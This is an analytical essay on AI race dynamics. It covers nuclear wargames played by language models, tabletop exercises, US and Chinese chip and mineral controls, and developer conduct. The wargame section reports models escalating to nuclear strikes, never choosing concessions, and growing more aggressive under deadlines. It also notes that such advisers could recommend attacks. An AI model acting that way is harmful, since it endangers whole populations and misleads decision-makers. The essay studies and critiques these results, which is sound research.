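*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) examined much more hostile steps. Payne had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next step, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the model intended.

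Two of the seven scenarios featured a rising challenger and a declining hegemon. Payne sees the results as strong support for two ideas from the study of power transitions, that rising powers take risks and that declining ones fight to keep their status. Models playing both sides generated arguments for acting before it was too late. The design cannot show that rising and declining states are equally dangerous, though the results may seem at first to suggest it.

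Payne's measure of risk-taking by rising powers mixes risers with decliners. His evidence is that "aggressors" escalated faster than defenders, but he gave the role of aggressor to State A in every game, and in one of the two scenarios State A was the declining hegemon. In one game of that scenario, Claude, playing State A, wrote that as the aggressor it had to act before its position got worse. This may be preventive reasoning, or the model may just have been doing what its role required.

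The instructions also supplied much of the argument, telling the rising power that this was its moment to challenge the established order and the hegemon that looking weak would speed up its decline. Claude also repeatedly cited the line "this opportunity may not come again", once as something the scenario explicitly stated and once as an instruction. The line does not appear in the scenario texts Payne published, so it may have come from the aggressor's briefing. He reports that models reasoned about a closing window in every game with a power transition. If he had told them the window was closing, this shows that they used the information, but not that a rising power would reach the same conclusion unprompted.

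The simulation also had no rule that made the rising power grow stronger over time, though fighting could weaken either side. Each state began with the same forces whether the scenario described it as the rising power or the hegemon. State A had 1,944 nuclear warheads and State B had 347, so in one scenario the "rising" power started with more than five times as many warheads as the hegemon. The scenarios therefore test how models respond to a description of a power shift, whereas Tingley's experiment changed the players' actual strength in the game.

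At most six of the 21 games involved a power transition, and which model was playing seems to have mattered more than its role. In the games without a deadline, Claude won all six of its games against the other models, while GPT-5.2 lost all four of its own. In a scenario about the credibility of alliances, Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, but two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. An adviser using these models to predict what a rising state would do would get different predictions from different models.

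### What a deadline changed

Deadlines made a clearer difference than rising or declining roles did, though mostly for GPT-5.2. It won none of its open-ended games against other models but six of its eight games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the open-ended games and in all of those with a deadline. The average severity of its actions, on Payne's scale of up to 1,000, was 78 in open-ended games and 200 in games with a deadline. Claude's and Gemini's averages hardly changed.

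In one game, the side with more territory after turn 15 would win control of an entire mineral deposit. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and wrote that it had no later turn in which to recover. It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left after the current one, and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In both games, GPT-5.2 acted like the laggard in bargaining theory that acts before its losses become permanent. The games also show how a leader can misjudge a rival that has held back only because it still had time.

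The change cannot be attributed to deadlines alone, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening texts. In one, Payne told each side that its opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Running each scenario both with and without a deadline would show how much of the change came from time pressure.

The scoring system encouraged escalation even without a deadline. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Payne found it remarkable that no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The results of earlier turns gave the models little evidence that restraint helped, so the lack of concessions may partly reflect the rules. The game also had no aftermath, so a leader who used nuclear weapons on the last turn could win without having to govern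 what was left.

People have usually been more reluctant than the models. Reid Pauly studied records of Cold War wargames for *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) and found that American officials and experts were generally unwilling to use nuclear weapons even in a game. Payne also cites work by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. His tournament is therefore better evidence about these models than about governments. It could still matter for AI rivalry, since defence ministries are exploring the use of AI in crisis decisions. An AI adviser that becomes more aggressive when told that time is running out could recommend an attack to a government that fears decline.

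### People around a table

Simulations with human players avoid some of these problems. In the tabletop exercise *Intelligence Rising*, people play the US and Chinese governments and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years.

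States that were behind often started conflicts near the end of a game to stop the leader from locking in its advantage. Bargaining theory predicts this behaviour from a laggard that can still do serious damage but soon won't be able to. It fits less well with Organski's theory, in which the danger comes from a challenger that is catching up. These players also differed from a threatened leader because they had no dominant position to protect.

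Besides recurring conflict, players reached international agreements that often came under strain, and cybersecurity strongly affected how the race developed. The games allow a wider range of behaviour than a laboratory race with two buttons, where nobody can propose a treaty or steal a rival's model. Players can also invent steps that the designers of a formal model would have left out, and an adviser can learn from a game which options a government might overlook.

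The format is much weaker as a test of causes. The same team does not play the same game as both leader and laggard, so a laggard may have been warlike only because its players were. Facilitators also help shape the story. Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied largely on facilitators' experience, which may give too much weight to dramatic endings because people remember a war better than a quiet negotiation. A count of conflicts by position and turn would be more convincing, particularly if it included the laggards that did nothing.

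The approaching end of the exercise could also explain the timing of the conflicts, since a player who is losing with half an hour left has little reason to save anything for later. Payne's deadline games have the same weakness, so the agreement between his results and those from *Intelligence Rising* is weaker evidence than it first appears. Fernández Domingos and Han partly avoided the problem by ending their race at random, although players knew it could not stop before the fifth round. Governments rarely know when a rivalry will end, and they have to live with the consequences of a conflict. A government that was behind would have as strong a motive to escalate as a losing player only if it believed the leader was about to gain a permanent advantage.

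### From players to governments

None of the AI simulations separates the effect of a player's current position from the effect of its trend. A better experiment would randomly assign starting positions and growth rates, so that some leaders' margins grew while others' shrank. Leaders and rivals would see the same figures, and the instructions would describe the numbers without calling anyone a challenger or a hegemon. If declining leaders took more risks than rising leaders with the same current advantage, the trend would be the likely cause. Researchers could then vary the value of second place to see whether a higher value made either side more patient.

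Such a test would also need to spread the harm from a failed gamble among the players. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, only the winner bore the loss from a setback, whereas a serious AI accident could hurt both competing countries and people elsewhere. If everyone shares the harm, players might be more careful because they fear a rival's accident, or less careful because they bear only part of the damage from their own. Race models predict both responses under different assumptions, and existing experiments provide almost no evidence on which is stronger.

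Governments also know less about their rivals than the players did. Participants in the AI race experiment saw their rival's last choice and exact position before each new round. Governments often misjudge both, as the United States did with Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. While a player who copies an Unsafe move is responding to something that happened, a government may abandon caution because of a rumour about a secret training run, and its rival may then respond to that.

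Government decisions also pass through ministries, legislatures and military commands. These can delay a rash step, but they can also reward officials who exaggerate a rival's progress to obtain larger budgets. A person playing a game for £2 doesn't deal with any such officials. Small stakes may make people careless, while the prospect of losing a war would make most of them cautious, so it isn't clear whether laboratory games overstate or understate the temptation to take risks. Randomly assigning starting positions could show what causes a person to take more risk in a game, but not how a cabinet would act after months of conflicting intelligence.

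## What governments have done

The actions of the United States and China since October 2022 are the most direct evidence of who escalates, because both have taken costly steps whose dates can be compared with the state of the AI race. Their motives are harder to establish, since governments act for several reasons at once and tend to publish only those that reflect well on them.

The United States led throughout, but its lead in AI models, as measured by user ratings, was narrow in early 2025 and again in the summer of 2026. If leaders escalate when threatened, the United States would probably have done so during or soon after those periods. If challengers push hardest, most of the hostile steps would probably have come from China.

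### American controls on chips

| Date | American move | Position at the time | Step | Stated motive | Another plausible motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Far ahead | Denying inputs | Slowing China's military modernisation | Keeping the largest possible lead |
| October 2023 | Limits on more chips, tools and countries | Far ahead | Denying inputs | Closing loopholes | Slowing China's commercial AI after ChatGPT |
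| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, limiting chip exports to most of the world | Ahead | Denying inputs | Keeping AI from adversaries | Keeping the largest data centres in America |
| May to December 2025 | Dropping the Diffusion Rule, allowing sales of better chips | Small lead in models, large one in chips | Easing | Helping American companies | Avoiding Chinese retaliation |
| September 2026 | Refusing to work with China on AI safety | Ahead | Moving faster, by declining to slow down | Keeping the lead | Distrust of Chinese promises |
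| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | Ahead, with the model gap widening | Denying inputs | Stopping evasion of earlier rules | Pressure from China hawks after lost elections |

The rules of October 2022 targeted items that China could use to modernise its military, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Three weeks earlier, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had given a broader reason. He said the United States used to be content with staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. ChatGPT had not yet come out and China was far behind in AI, so the United States was acting from great strength, much like the stronger states in *Unfair fights* that attack weak but rising ones.

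A year later the Commerce Department changed how it measured chips, which brought weaker ones under the rules. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries, by Mondaq's count. But Chinese companies found they could rent the chips they were no longer allowed to buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that Malaysia alone was adding about three gigawatts of data centres over a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide total at the start of 2024.

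President Biden issued the Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before he left office. It sorted countries into three tiers and exempted close allies. According to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would keep the most advanced AI away from foreign adversaries, while Nvidia complained that it would squander America's advantage. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed Silicon Valley, came out on 20 January, so it cannot have prompted the rule.

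After R1, the United States eased its chip controls in the year when Chinese models came closest in the ratings, which fits poorly with the theory that threatened leaders escalate. In April 2025 President Trump's administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but it dropped the Diffusion Rule in May and allowed H20 sales again in July. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200. He argued for selling chips by saying that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His argument resembles Lieshout's objection to Grieco.

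### The rule on rented chips

The Commerce Department introduced a rule on rented chips on 16 November 2026. Under the rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. That is less than 1 percent of the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. The rule also covers chips already abroad, since a data centre needs permission before it starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold.

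The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* quotes Institute for Progress estimates that, by the end of 2027, China would have got nearly a third of its advanced computing from rented foreign data centres and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. Losing this computing could hurt China, but how much it loses depends on enforcement.

The department says that its 2023 rule already banned such rentals. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats this claim with open amusement. The department had previously advised that computing sold as a service fell outside its rules, and it had lobbied for a law to cover remote access, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. Beijing says the rule violates understandings between the two presidents. Whoever is right, a leading country that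 finds new prohibitions in old rules makes its other promises harder to believe. This is the commitment problem again, except that here the stronger side is causing it now.

The rule's timing is hard to interpret. By November the gap in models had already widened again, so a leader that reacts to threats should have been relaxing. But the rule had been long awaited and ran to 132 pages, so officials may have started work on it during or before the July alarm. It also came too late to explain much of the Chinese slowdown before November, although stricter enforcement of older rules might explain it.

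Domestic politics is another possible explanation. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a leading opponent of chip controls, was caught up in a scandal over alleged Chinese espionage, which Beijing called a smear. Both events strengthened the hawks. The government was also divided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling chips to China, and according to his own department's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and ordered its release. Theories that treat a state as a single actor with one fear about the future cannot explain why the Commerce Department issued a rule it seems not to have wanted.

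### Moving faster in Washington and Beijing

Both governments have also pushed their developers to go faster. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces how the idea of a race took hold in the United States, up to Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In February 2025, weeks after the release of DeepSeek-R1, Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. Unlike the chip controls, the pressure to go faster seems to have increased when the challenger came close to catching up.

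China's government sped up its AI effort when it was far behind. It had first responded to ChatGPT cautiously, restricting deepfakes, censoring what models could say, and at one point making each company prepare as many as 70,000 test questions before releasing a model. By early 2024 many Chinese companies were building on Meta's free Llama models, and officials were worried. *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, reports that one leading AI company took calls from ten government agencies in a single month that spring, all urging it to act on Chinese models. Regulators simplified their reviews, and more than a dozen local governments offered researchers cheap computing, some of it on restricted American chips bought through underground channels.

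| Date | Chinese move | Position at the time | Step | Stated motive | Another plausible motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium | Far behind | Denying inputs | National security | Retaliation for chip controls |
| October 2023 | Proposal for global AI governance | Far behind | None | Safe AI that every country can use | Ending the chip controls |
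| Spring 2024 | Pressure on developers, looser rules, cheap computing | Far behind | Moving faster | Building Chinese models | Fear that America could block China's rise |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Behind | Denying inputs | National security | Retaliation for chip controls |
| April and October 2025 | Controls on rare earths | Close in models, far behind in chips | Denying inputs | National security | Retaliation, and leverage in trade talks |
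| November 2026 | Keeping the minerals ban suspended | Behind, with the model gap widening | Restraint | Preserving the presidents' understandings | Waiting for a better moment |

Beijing accepted slightly more risk by loosening the reviews, which had mostly controlled what models could output. The same investigation found that Beijing feared that falling behind would make it easier for the United States to stop China's return as a great power. It also found that the American controls of late 2023 convinced officials that developers needed more help. The attempt to deny China inputs had therefore made it move faster. However, DeepSeek's breakthrough did not come from state pressure. Its founder funded the work largely through his hedge fund, and the government embraced the company afterwards.

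Support for Chinese chips goes further back, but it grew as the controls tightened. In May 2024 the state set up its third national chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). By November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the best American AI chip that China could buy with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips. If he is right, China is giving up computing power now to avoid depending on a supplier that can cut it off. A country trying to win a race within a year or two would probably buy the chips.

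Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Its official plans are mostly about using AI. A plan from August 2025 sets targets for AI applications of more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Ding thinks the contest to use AI widely matters most, and a country can do well in it from second place. But China has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, so it may not accept second place for long.

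### Minerals as China's answer to chips

China dominates the supply of some materials used in advanced chips, though it cannot withhold the chips themselves. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to US government figures in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* describes gallium and germanium as the first metals China used to retaliate against chip controls, starting in August 2023.

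In December 2024 China banned the sale of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, one day after Washington tightened its chip controls. In April 2025 China restricted exports of seven rare earths in response to Trump's tariffs, as part of a trade war that would have happened without AI. In October it announced much broader export controls, shortly after Washington extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies.

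These controls worked. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month, the United States suspended the rule on subsidiaries for a year in exchange for a pause of the same length in China's October controls. Bessent confirmed the exchange in Telegraph India's *Trump and Xi announce pause on rare earth controls*. In November, China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, but exporters still needed licences for those metals, and the April controls on rare earths stayed in place. A separate ban on sales to American military users also remains in force, as the China analyst Bonnie Glaser notes in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

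When Washington published its rule on rented chips a year later, the suspension was about to expire, and China could have retaliated by letting it lapse. China threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The wider truce runs out on 10 January.

### China's proposals for shared rules

Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after the United States widened its chip export controls. It calls for human control of AI, tests of its risks, and an equal right for every country to develop it. It opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, with American support, a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which China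 wants to host in Shanghai.

These proposals would require little restraint from China, although they are sometimes cited as proof that China wants restraint while America wants to win. A ban on coercive measures would end the chip controls, and an organisation in Shanghai would give China some of the rule-setting power it lacks. China is trying to revise the existing order, as Organski expected of a challenger, but through diplomacy and long before parity. The safety proposals can be self-interested and still sincere, because a country that is behind would also suffer if the leader lost control of its AI, and could do less to prevent it.

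### The summits of 2026

At Busan, Xi suggested working together on AI, though The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025) found no sign of how the White House responded. In Washington in late September 2026, the US and China created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The dialogue was to meet again by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

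Trump made clear that the agreement would not slow anyone down. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", he told reporters on 26 September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, about twice what most measurements suggest, and thought China wanted a slowdown because it was losing. On 29 September he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, again to keep the lead, "despite Xi summit progress" (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

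Trump described himself as comfortably ahead and gave that as his reason for refusing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a large lead allows the frontrunner to be careful, but Trump drew the opposite conclusion and treated his lead as something to protect.

Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The outcome was narrower. Bessent announced afterwards that both presidents wanted a human involved in every major military operation. Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", reversing his September position, but gave no details. Growing technology outages at home had put Trump under pressure, and he had just replaced his cyber director.

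The more guarded Chinese account mentions preventing AI's safety risks and keeping AI under human control, but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on the meeting. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check it. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. Only the American side has described the new element, which is human control over a wider range of military operations.

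It is unclear whether officials compared methods of testing models. The promise about military decisions was also easy to make, because it doesn't weaken either side's position in the race. A weaker state might give up more by making it. Rendall and colleagues mention that automated nuclear launch could appeal to states that are losing ground and fear a surprise attack. If China is ever in that position, its silence on military limits will matter more than Bessent's announcement.

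### States further behind

Most other governments cannot withhold anything the two leading countries need, so they build what they can and ask for rules. The Netherlands is an exception because it makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven large AI computing centres for about €30 billion. An EU envoy has proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing power to 15 percent by 2030. These plans make more sense as insurance than as a bid for first place, which neither would put within Europe's reach, particularly since Trump also said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

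Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed, so the commitments don't apply to any government that could win the AI race.

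Countries outside the rivalry can also lose from it. The November rule on rented chips also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The earlier controls had brought the first four a boom in data centres, which the new ones may end. None of the five has taken any hostile step beyond complaining, which fits the bargaining model's prediction that a country far behind has too little to gain by acting.

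### Has the leader been the aggressor?

Critics of American policy often say that the United States, as the leader, escalated by denying China inputs, while China, as the challenger, only tried to catch up and asked for rules. Much of this is true. The United States restricted chips first, when China could not threaten its position, and has widened the restrictions several times. China imposed its early mineral controls in response. Xi raised cooperation on AI at three summits in thirteen months, and Trump turned much of it down.

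The criticism is less fair about what China has withheld. China has restricted mineral exports repeatedly, and its 2025 restrictions were broad enough to frighten manufacturers in many countries. China leads in gallium and rare earths, and the United States is looking for substitutes. Each government has withheld inputs whose supply it dominates, which suggests that control over supply explains who denies inputs to whom at least as well as rank in AI does.

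Fear of losing the lead doesn't explain the timing of American chip controls well. Washington tightened them in 2022, 2023 and January 2025, when its lead was comfortable, and eased them later in 2025, when its lead looked small. A defender of the theory could reply that chip controls take years to work, so a leader that expects to decline should impose them early. Sullivan's speech supports that reply. But the reply makes the theory hard to refute, because controls imposed at any size of lead can then be attributed to fear of future decline.

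Gilpin's weighing of costs and benefits explains the controls better. Washington had little to lose from them until China discovered how much damage it could do with its minerals, and then Washington backed down. Gilpin's approach explains the November 2026 rule less well, because China could still do that damage. Perhaps American officials expected Xi to hold back to protect the truce, and so far he has.

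Events in 2025 support half of the prediction that both sides push hardest near parity. China imposed its most aggressive mineral controls when its models were close to the American ones, but Washington was loosening its chip rules at the same time. China's confidence that year came from its hold on rare earths, which it would have had even with much worse models.

### Restraint, weakness or patience

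Hawks in Washington respond that China behaves well because it is weak and will stop when it no longer has to. They could cite the retired general who attributed China's firmer response to the 2010 Taiwan arms sale to its new strength. They could also cite China's use of rare earths, an area where it was strong and did not hesitate to act.

Chinese officials give some support to this view. In November, Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, explained Beijing's patience about the new chip rule by saying, "We do have many options." Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article describes a quiet consensus in Beijing that hostility will return after Trump leaves office, if not before. China therefore wants to secure what it can in the meantime, while taking a harder line with Japan and the Philippines.

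Xi has other reasons to want calm, as he faces a party congress in 2027 and is still purging senior officials. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks Beijing is courting Trump because the alternative is a spiral of further controls. China was also less reckless with rare earths than it would have to be for the hawks to be right. It traded its October controls for American concessions within weeks, although it could have held out for an end to all the chip controls.

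A rising power also does better by waiting, according to bargaining theory. If Huawei gains on Nvidia, as Epoch AI expects, any confrontation will go better for China later. Patience therefore explains China's restraint in November just as well as weakness does, and under either explanation the restraint may be temporary. The two explanations differ on what should happen if China stops rising. A weak state that loses hope of catching up should stay quiet, but a state that was waiting to grow stronger loses its reason to wait and, if it can still do serious damage, may act before its position gets worse. The rule on rented chips could test which explanation is right, because it threatens the computing power that China was counting on while its own chips improve.

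Observers will not be able to tell which explanation is right until China has more to withhold. If China had competitive chips, continuing to sell them to everyone would count against the hawks' view, while cutting off American allies would confirm it. Until then, American policy has to work under both explanations, which is an argument against controls so severe that a patient rival concludes it has nothing to gain by waiting.

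### Is it an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued that military AI competition was not an arms race. Scholars use that term when rivals build up their forces unusually fast in response to each other, and military AI took up less than 1 percent of the American defence budget. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like the computer than the missile. Scharre still thought the competition dangerous. Militaries that believe they are in a race may skimp on testing and field systems they don't understand, so calling the competition an arms race can make it more dangerous.

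Spending on AI has risen sharply since he wrote, but most of it is commercial. Investors put $104 billion into American AI start-ups in the first half of 2025 alone, according to the Wall Street Journal investigation, which finds a closer parallel in the long Cold War competition over computers than in the race to the moon. The term "arms race" fits military AI better. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes arms race dynamics as already visible there, as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share battlefield lessons.

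Scharre's objection to the term "arms race" holds for most of what the two governments have done, and there is another reason to avoid it. In an arms race, each side builds, and a treaty can limit what they build. Washington and Beijing have put much of their effort into stopping each other from building, Washington with chip bans and Beijing with mineral bans. The Busan agreement, which did the most to ease tensions, exchanged concessions on a US blacklist for concessions on Chinese rare earths and did not limit any AI system.

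## What AI developers have done

About ten companies build models near the frontier, and they often overtake each other. Their conduct is therefore better evidence than that of the United States and China, which supply only a few cases, of whether being behind makes an actor hurry, take risks or disrupt its rivals. Each action needs a date to show whether the developer was behind at the time, because a developer can be first in October and third in November.

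The table lists the clearest cases, with ranks taken from Arena or the Artificial Analysis index.

| Date | Developer | Rank at the time | Conduct | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | Close behind | Published the weights of R1 | Faster |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Among the leaders | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival lacked them | More risk |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | At or near the top | Dropped its pledge to pause | More risk |
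| July 2026 | Moonshot | Third on release | Released Kimi K3 | Faster |
| August and September 2026 | OpenAI | Among the leaders | Paused some of its work twice and shelved a model | Restraint |
| October and November 2026 | Google | Apparently behind, then first | Released four models in seven weeks | Faster |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Just behind Google | Released Claude Fable 5.2 | Faster |

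### Who releases fastest

In July 2026, the leading AI companies released new models at least as often as their challengers, which suggests that challengers were not the only ones in a hurry. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta that came out close together, and Kimi K3 came out in the middle of the same month.

Releases came even faster in the autumn, when three companies put out four models at or near the top of the Artificial Analysis index in three weeks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. This fits the prediction that everyone pushes hardest when the race is close.

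Google's part in it looks more like a challenger's effort to catch up. ABC News did not include Google in its list of companies whose newer models had passed Kimi K3 by mid-September, but six weeks later Google was first. According to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, so the rapid releases began when the company was behind and continued after it had caught up.

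Release dates are a rough measure of speed, because a company can keep developing models that it does not release. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

### Open weights as a challenger's strategy

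Publishing a model's weights makes most sense for a developer that has a good model but few chips. It cannot serve millions of customers itself, but if it gives the model away, customers and cloud companies pay for the computing. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 under a licence that allowed commercial use. The company became famous within a week, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Although R1 was not better than the best American model, it disrupted the leaders by making investors doubt how much anyone could charge for such models.

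Other challengers have had different reasons. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it can earn money when customers run its free Qwen models there. Moonshot, which published Kimi K2 in July 2025, gained a reputation abroad. By September 2026 its Kimi K3 was winning American users as a cheaper alternative to the leading models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), which carried an Associated Press report. Winning American customers has also provoked opposition in Congress. In November, two Republican House committee chairmen complained that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese open-weight models, and they wanted to bar the models from federal contract work, The Record reported.

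In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued that Meta could release the weights of its Llama models for free because selling access to models was not its business, and that he did not want to depend on a rival's closed system. Rivals, including Chinese companies, also built on Llama. A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, and its newer Muse Spark models are closed.

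Developers generally give away the models they don't expect to sell. Their rank matters because a model near the top is easier to sell, but it doesn't fully explain when they stop publishing. Meta moved away from publishing when Llama was falling behind and the company had begun to spend heavily on catching up. Alibaba published most of its Qwen models but kept the weights of Qwen3-Max, its strongest model in September 2025, private. In August 2025, OpenAI published two small gpt-oss models, its first open language models since 2019, and two days later released the much stronger GPT-5 as a closed model. DeepSeek has kept publishing its main models, but it has not yet had an outright lead to protect.

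Releasing a model's weights also creates a risk that the developer cannot undo, because anyone can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that an independent tracker found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models faring worst. This makes open developers the riskier group, although a cautious developer who publishes a weak model might create less danger than a closed company that sells a strong one.

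### Distillation

Challengers can also learn from the leaders' models without permission. On 8 September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which accuses six Chinese companies of doing this: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

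The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it greatly shortens development and cuts its cost. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

Some of the details don't support such a strong claim. The advisory lists 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 first came out in January 2025, before any of the listed models except some in the GPT-4 family. The list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025, so their outputs could have improved only later versions of DeepSeek's models. Distillation may therefore better explain how DeepSeek kept up than how it made the breakthrough that alarmed Silicon Valley. The list for Moonshot includes one of the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had published for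 anyone to use.

The most serious accusation is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 became public in June 2026 and K3 came out in mid-July, so Moonshot had at most about six weeks to use the data, and the US government had suspended Fable 5 for part of that time. Moonshot could have used the data to refine K3 in the last stage of training, but it hardly had time to build the model around it.

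China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. In the translation given in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry calls the accusation baseless and describes distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. The ministry also said that American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The charge of double standards is only partly fair, because a developer that publishes its weights under a permissive licence invites others to learn from them, whereas the American companies' terms forbid it.

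A developer that only distills other developers' models will always be behind them, but one that copies from several leaders and adds its own research might overtake any of them. The money it saves by copying can pay for that research. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead saw distillation as a sign of weakness, saying on the day of the advisory, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us".

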